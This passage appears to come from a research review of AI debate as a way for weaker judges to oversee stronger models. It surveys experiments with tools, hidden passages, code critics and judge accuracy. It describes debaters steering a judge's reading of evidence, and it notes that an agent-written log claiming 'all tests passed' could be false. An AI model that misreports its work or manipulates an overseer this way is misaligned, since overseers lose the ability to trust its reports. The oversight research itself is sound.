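Even large sets of tests miss faults. Shi and colleagues examined programs for 2,000 competition problems from CodeContests+, the dataset used for Elasky and colleagues' code debates. The dataset's tests accepted 14% to 16% of the incorrect programs. Adding counterexamples aimed at particular programs reduced this to about 4%. Some of the programs that Elasky and colleagues counted as correct were therefore probably faulty.

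A programmer can also hide a fault from tests on purpose. Sinha and colleagues collected 345 incorrect contest submissions, 21 of which contained code that gave a wrong answer only when a particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. The programmers may have wanted to bait rivals, who earn points for breaking other people's programs. Random tests would almost never include that number, but Sinha and colleagues describe the inserted code as quite overt. A critic could find it by reading the program, then prove the fault to the judge by running the program once with that number in the input.

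A program can fail a test and still be correct. Elasky and colleagues used AI reviewers to examine BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks, and flagged 552 specifications as ambiguous. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test.

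Flaws like this make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on the uncorrected tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests after reading a debate, compared with 30% after reading only the program. Elasky and colleagues attribute the increase to faulty specifications and tests.

A critic's failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence that a program is correct if the critic is poor at finding them. The same applies to a claim that something never happens in a story. In early 2025, the best model that Sinha and colleagues tested found counterexamples for fewer than 10% of a deliberately hard set of incorrect programs, although it could solve almost half of the problems from scratch. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which used a different set, DeepSeek V3.2 found counterexamples for 65% of the incorrect programs with reasoning turned on and 24%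 with it turned off.

Suppose a judge is 50% sure that a program is correct, and such a critic then finds nothing wrong with it. The judge should now be only 52% sure if the critic catches 9% of wrong programs, and 74% sure if it catches 65%. Neither figure would justify using the program for anything important.

### What a retrieved source establishes

A search tool can show that a source contains a claim, much as quotation matching does for a single story. In the hospital case, a search might return a press release saying that the triage rule cut waits by a quarter. The manager would then know that the hospital had published the claim, but would still have to judge whether comparing spring with summer is fair.

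Automatic scores can blur the distinction between matching a source and being true. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer in a debate a "faithfulness" score, the share of its statements that the retrieved documents support. An answer that accurately repeats a document's mistake would get the highest score.

Better searching doesn't help when the judge misreads what the search returns. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tests this using collections of documents so small that almost any search would succeed. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Letting a model plan further searches multiplied the number of model calls without improving accuracy. The remaining errors arose when the judge read the evidence or when the system validated the verdict.

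If the judge misreads the evidence, an opposing debater could help by pointing out the misread sentence, but it could also encourage the misreading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a judge may verify the right proposition while a debater steers how the judge interprets the evidence.

### What a formal proof establishes

A proof checker such as Lean tests every step, so it can catch a flaw even in the middle of a long argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, a day after the proof's release. They confirmed separately that the proof was valid and that it proved the right statement. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) likewise pairs machine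 checks with an explanation of why the formal theorems express the hypothesis.

Experts have already agreed on the formal statement of an old mathematical conjecture, but someone has to write the statement for a new question, and a dishonest proposer could write one that avoids the difficulty. Suppose the proposer in the hospital example submits a Lean proof that its program gives the right average for every file in which each treatment time is later on the clock than the arrival time. Lean would accept the proof, but the condition excludes the patient who arrived at 23:50, so the proof doesn't cover the disputed input.

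The critic would point to that condition, and the manager would have to compare it with the words "treated that day", just as before. The manager can ignore the proof, which may be thousands of lines long. The formal statement is much shorter, but a manager who can't read Lean would need a translation, and the debaters could argue about the translation too.

### Experiments with tools

Few experiments have given debaters tools, and fewer have compared results with and without them. The clearest comparison comes from Jeong and colleagues. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini discussed whether a claim was true. One could search a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other could search the web, and each query returned three documents. After reading the other's answer, each could write a new query. A third copy judged the claim only if the two had not reached an acceptable agreement after three rounds.

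Jeong and colleagues used 200 claims from each of four datasets. Average accuracy was 52% when the debaters had no tools, 63% when both had the same tool, and 71% when each had a different one, so much of the benefit came from having two kinds of source. Retrieval alone was not enough, since a single model scored 44% with a search tool and 47% without one. The researchers attribute this drop to irrelevant and incomplete documents.

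*MAD-Fact* (2025), which uses several models to check the facts in long answers, also reports worse results when the models can't search. The models in both systems cooperate, so although the results show that search helps models find facts, they don't show how a judge would cope with a debater who searches for misleading sources.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tested debaters with assigned positions on 100 school mathematics problems, giving a calculator to some debaters but not to the judge. It measured how much more probability the judge gave to an answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The difference was 62 percentage points when the judge read no arguments, 68 to 71 with debate and 14 to 18 with consultancy.

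These averages combine debaters with and without calculators, so they don't show whether the calculator helped. It probably made little difference, because under the instructions the wrong answers were to contain conceptual errors, on the grounds that debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make arithmetic mistakes. A calculator can't be used to determine, for example, whether "four more than last time" means adding four or subtracting it.

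Two of the counterexample studies also tested tools. Neither used a judge, but finding a failing input is a large part of a critic's job.

| Task | Tool | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims, Jeong and colleagues | Two kinds of search | 52% | 71% |
| Breaking programs with o3-mini, Sinha and colleagues | Code execution | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Breaking programs with DeepSeek-R1, Sinha and colleagues | Code execution | 5.2% | 6.5% |
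| Breaking programs with GPT-5-Mini, Shi and colleagues | An analyst that runs code before the attack | 49.9% | 51.4% |

Search gave the models facts they lacked. Running code helped much less, presumably because the hard part is thinking of an input that might make the code fail. Letting the models revise failed attacks helped more than running code. Without revision, GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6%.

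None of these studies tested whether a weak judge reaches better verdicts after seeing the output of a run, which is what mattered in the hospital example. Many debate experiments use code or mathematics without offering such a check. Elasky and colleagues' judges had to trace programs by reading them, and Arcadia Alignment's judge scored Lean proofs without a report from Lean. In such experiments, researchers use the tests or the proof checker to get their reference answers. The results show how well judges do by reading alone, and would probably change if debaters could call the checker. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest code execution, web search and formal verification as the next tools to try.

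### Committing to the detail of a simulation

Some checks would settle a dispute but take too long to run, and one informal proposal deals with simulations of this kind. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a submarine will stay watertight at a depth of one kilometre, and trusts simulation software that divides the submarine into cells. The simulation would be reliable with very small cells but would take thousands of years to run, and with large cells it might produce a wrong answer.

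Each debater therefore commits to a cell size below which its answer will always hold:

1. The "yes" debater claims that every simulation with cells of 1 centimetre or less will show a watertight submarine.
2. The "no" debater claims that every simulation with cells of 1 millimetre or less will show a leak.
3. The software runs the simulation with the smaller of the two sizes, 1 millimetre. Both claims cover this run and they predict opposite results, so one of them has to fail.

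An honest debater who knows a small enough size should win, because their claim also covers any smaller size the opponent names. The result doesn't prove the winner's whole claim, since a finer simulation might still give a different answer, but the loser had the chance to demand one.

The opponent can abuse that chance by demanding a simulation too large to run. In three dimensions, shrinking the cells from 1 centimetre to 1 millimetre wide multiplies their number by 1,000, and shrinking them further to a thousandth of a millimetre multiplies it by another billion. The rules would need a limit on extra detail or a penalty for requesting it, and the proposal does not settle these incentives. If the simulation would take too long to run, the debaters could argue over its steps instead, as in the debates about long computations. The engineer would still have to decide whether the software includes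 everything that matters, such as the quality of the welds.

### When to stop debating and run the check

Debate is unnecessary if a checker that is practical to run can answer the whole question and nobody disputes how the question was formalised. As Li and colleagues note, developers already train models on numerical answers, checkable proofs and automated tests. A judge and a critic would only add errors to such training. In Google DeepMind's 2026 study, rewards based on true answers produced a more accurate proposer than debate did.

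A checker that can answer only part of the question can serve as the end point of recursion. The debaters narrow their disagreement to something the checker can test, and the judge reads the result. Recursion can also stop earlier this way. In a debate over a computation with a million steps, it takes 20 halvings to reach a single step that the judge can check by hand, but only 10 if the checker can rerun 1,000 steps. The honest debater then has to choose the faulty half 10 times instead of 20, which matters when it isn't sure where the flaw is.

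The checker has to cover the disputed part, though. In the iceberg debates, software could have confirmed every displacement calculation without detecting that "the iceberg" had changed meaning. In the original hospital debate, a program could calculate the average wait for both summers from the records, and neither side should then be allowed to dispute those numbers. The manager would still have to decide whether last summer is a fair comparison.

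## Do hidden-passage experiments represent real oversight?

Hidden-passage debates create an information gap. The judge could probably answer the question after reading the story, but the experimenters withhold the story. A supervisor of advanced AI will also face a skill gap, and could read everything relevant but still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. For example, a program that calculates both summers' average waits gives the hospital manager missing information, but deciding whether last summer is a fair comparison takes skill.

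In 2024, Kenton and colleagues objected that the judge in hidden-passage experiments is "artificially" limited. They expected superhuman AI to surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in factual knowledge. If hidden-passage debates succeed because they show the judge the right passages, they are only weak evidence that debate exposes bad reasoning.

### A question that no quotation can settle

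Suppose a second hospital has tried the triage rule, and the manager has all of its figures:

| | Last summer | This summer |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 400, waiting 30 minutes on average | 600, waiting 35 minutes |
| Minor cases | 600, waiting 100 minutes | 400, waiting 110 minutes |
| Everyone | 72 minutes | 65 minutes |

Both groups waited longer than before, so the seven-minute fall in the overall average doesn't show that the rule worked. The average fell only because more of this summer's patients were urgent, and hospitals treat urgent patients sooner.

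A verified quotation from the table would not help the manager, who already has every number. The honest debater has to explain why the overall average is misleading, and the manager has to follow that explanation while the opponent insists that the average is what matters.

Many real questions also have no agreed text to check answers against. In a short story, the narration usually settles what happened. But if the manager asks whether to keep the rule for another year, no document contains the answer, and studies of similar rules may have conflicting results. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may know things from training that they can't easily cite. They also leave open how well their method would work if debaters had to quote from a whole scientific literature.

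### The case for hiding the text

Khan and colleagues hid the text so that the judge would have to rely on the debaters. A judge who can see the text may solve the problem alone, in which case the experiment measures the judge's own ability. Hiding the text also let them use the most capable model available as the judge, which mattered because weaker models were poor at weighing arguments.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the trade-off between hiding information from the judge and using a weaker model as the judge. Hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, but future AI systems will probably also reason better and be more persuasive than their judges. A weaker judge captures more of that difference, but it may reason too poorly to follow a debate, which would make its verdicts very noisy.

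Michael and colleagues argue that language models already draw on far more information than any one supervisor has. A story too long to quote in full is a small version of that problem. They concede that this is a "limited notion of expertise gap" and that the results may not carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion.

Some real oversight resembles a hidden-passage debate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) include summarizing long documents and coding agents' activity among the tasks for which developers lack reference answers. An agent that works for several days might leave a log of two million words, which would take a person more than 130 hours to read. A debater who could point to the ten lines that matter would be very useful, even to a supervisor who fully understands the work.

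A log differs from a story in two ways, though. The supervisor can usually open and search the log. The agent may also have written much of it, so a quotation such as "all tests passed" could match the log exactly and still be false.

Khan and colleagues also chose hidden passages partly for practical reasons, because their debates without hidden information had failed. When GPT-4 acted as both debaters and the judge on ten benchmarks, debate beat simpler methods on only one, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from debates between copies of GPT-4. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

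### When judges could open the story

Two earlier studies gave judges brief access to the text. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All could open the story. Some also saw both sides' quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments.

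The researchers reported accuracy separately according to which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who skimmed and people who read it all | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Only people who skimmed | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only people who read it all | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

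Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. With arguments added, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with quotations alone. Distrust may have mattered more than the time limit. Reading two arguments takes up much of the 90 seconds allowed, but pilot tests with limits of 60 to 120 seconds gave similar results. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled.

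These arguments did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose the 16 best judges from a pilot, gave them five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong about 17%. After reading arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. A scoring rule that rewarded abstaining more generously lowered the error rate to about 13% with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

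Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and all four types averaged more than 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they attacked.

A judge who can open a text but can't read all of it is much like a supervisor with a long log. In the one-turn study, such judges benefited when someone pointed them to relevant passages, but not when someone also told them how to interpret those passages. The debates were very short, however, and the judges couldn't ask questions.

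### Nine tasks with and without a hidden article

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two settings. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave every question two possible answers:

- Three datasets had an article that only the debaters could read: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short articles) and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA with explanatory articles.
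- Five had no article: GPQA in its ordinary form, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA, school mathematics and logic puzzles.
- One, MMMU, had college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was always the debater or consultant in the main experiment. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, although only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images. The researchers tested debate and consultancy, with both assigned and self-chosen answers. They also had each judge answer the questions directly, with and without the article if there was one.

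Debate with assigned answers produced more accurate verdicts than assigned consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with a judge who answered alone, without seeing any article, was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate on hidden-article tasks | Debate on text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
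| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, debate and answering alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was at least as skilled as the debaters. In the two middle rows, debate clearly helped when it could supply missing information, but otherwise helped little or not at all. Every judge was most accurate when it simply read the article, so debate was an imperfect substitute for the text even on the hidden-article tasks.

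The researchers also found that better debaters led to more accurate verdicts on the hidden-article tasks, but that debater skill made less difference on the text tasks with nothing hidden. They suggest that judges depend more on debaters who have information the judges can't get elsewhere.

The judge models may also have been unprepared for the job. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate was unfamiliar to them, because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before their verdict either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. A weak judge's own reasoning may have displaced better reasoning in the debate.

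### Visible tasks in 2026

The 2026 experiments show that debate can help when nothing is hidden from the judge. Debate improved the proposer's mathematics in Google DeepMind's training study, and Elasky and colleagues found that it helped some judges on code and logic puzzles.

In that second study, each model's success at solving the problems alone gives a rough measure of the skill gap:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Did debate help? |
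|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | No |

Debate helped across the two widest gaps, even though the judges could see the whole puzzle. Puzzles may suit debate especially well, since a model that can't discover a rule may still be able to test a proposed one against the examples. On code, the critic's advantage over the judge at recognising wrong solutions predicted the result, but the size of the gap didn't.

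Studies with human judges and no hidden text are rarer. When Carro and colleagues had people judge debates about little-known technologies, accuracy rose but stayed well below the level that human judges reached in the best-known hidden-passage experiments. The debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, still knew more about the subjects than the judges did, but the judges had no source to check claims against, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely cause is that about half the judges began with a false belief, whereas people rarely have firm views about a story they haven't read.

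A weak judge may also find an adversarial debate hard to use. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two consultants resolve their disagreement step by step. For one pair of consultants, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison is small, but it fits the worry that a skill gap between judge and debaters can make the judge less able to use the arguments meant to help bridge that gap.

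Delivering passages to the judge probably accounts for most of the large gains in hidden-passage debates, but it can't explain the gains on visible puzzles, code and mathematics. Those gains show that debate can also help a judge find mistakes in an answer, though this help depends much more on the models involved. The failures of 2023 and 2024 may therefore partly reflect weak models, and Khan and colleagues were right to suggest trying again with better ones.

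### Differences that confound the comparison

Hidden information is far from the only difference between these studies:

| Study | What the judge could read | Debaters; judges | Compared with | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | The story, for 90 seconds | People; crowd workers | Story and quotations | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The story, for five minutes | People; selected freelancers | Story and quotations | No |
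| Michael and colleagues | Quotations | Skilled people; people | Assigned consultancy | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations | GPT-4-Turbo; people and models | Assigned consultancy; no arguments | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), text tasks with nothing hidden | Everything | Gemini 1.5 Pro; mostly weaker models | No arguments | Little or not at all |
| Elasky and colleagues | Everything | Models from 2025 and 2026; weaker models | Open consultancy | In three of five pairings |
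| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Everything | Trained Gemini model; weaker model | Training without a critic | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | No source text | Claude Opus 4.5; people | The judges' earlier answers | Yes |

How well debate appears to work depends heavily on the baseline. On the 2024 tasks with nothing hidden, debate beat assigned consultancy but mostly failed to beat a judge working alone, so a study that compared it only with consultancy would have reported a success. Conversely, the baseline was much stronger in the two studies by Parrish and colleagues than in the work of Michael and colleagues, because Parrish's judges could search the story and read quotations from both sides even without arguments.

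The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues could also question debaters and ask for more rounds, while those in the 2022 studies read fixed arguments. This probably can't explain the whole difference in results, since Khan and colleagues got equally good results from fixed transcripts.

### Separating evidence from argument

One experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would take a set of finished hidden-passage debates and show each to several groups of judges:

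| Group | What the judges see |
|---|---|
| A | The question and the two answers |
| B | The same, plus every quotation from the debate, without the arguments |
| C | The quotations and the arguments |
| D | The whole story, with time to read it |
| E | The whole story and the arguments |
| F | As many words as in B, chosen by a search tool with no side to defend |

The improvement from A to B measures the value of the evidence. The change from B to C shows whether arguments help judges interpret it, and the change from D to E shows whether arguments help judges who already have all the information. Comparing B with F shows whether opposing debaters find better passages than a neutral search.

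Two groups have run parts of this experiment. In the quotations-only test by Khan and colleagues, the judge was more accurate than in full debates, so evidence alone could account for the whole gain from debate with that judge. But the debaters knew they could only quote, and may have chosen different passages than they would have in an ordinary debate. The one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same quotations with and without the arguments. It too found no benefit from the arguments, although its judges could also search the story.

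Arnesen and colleagues provide weaker evidence. On questions they classed as easy, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate and 82.2% when they read two consultants' cases together. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%. Seeing both sides' evidence seems to have been enough for the easy questions, while debate may have added something on the hard ones.

The amount of evidence can't be the explanation, since human consultants showed judges more of the story than human debaters did. Even if arguments contribute nothing, an opposing AI may still be useful, because a supervisor can't assume that a single AI will choose passages fairly.

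Testing whether debate helps people reason requires a similar experiment on tasks where nothing is hidden. At the second hospital, one group of managers would learn only that the honest debater's answer is "no". Another would also get a pointer, "compare urgent and minor cases separately", and a third would get the full explanation. Each group would also hear the opponent's case in the same form. If the answers alone worked as well as the explanations, the managers would probably be deferring to whichever debater they trusted. If the pointers worked as well as the explanations, debate would be helping by directing attention, much as a quotation does in a long story. The experiment would show that the arguments themselves had improved the managers' reasoning only if the full explanations worked best.
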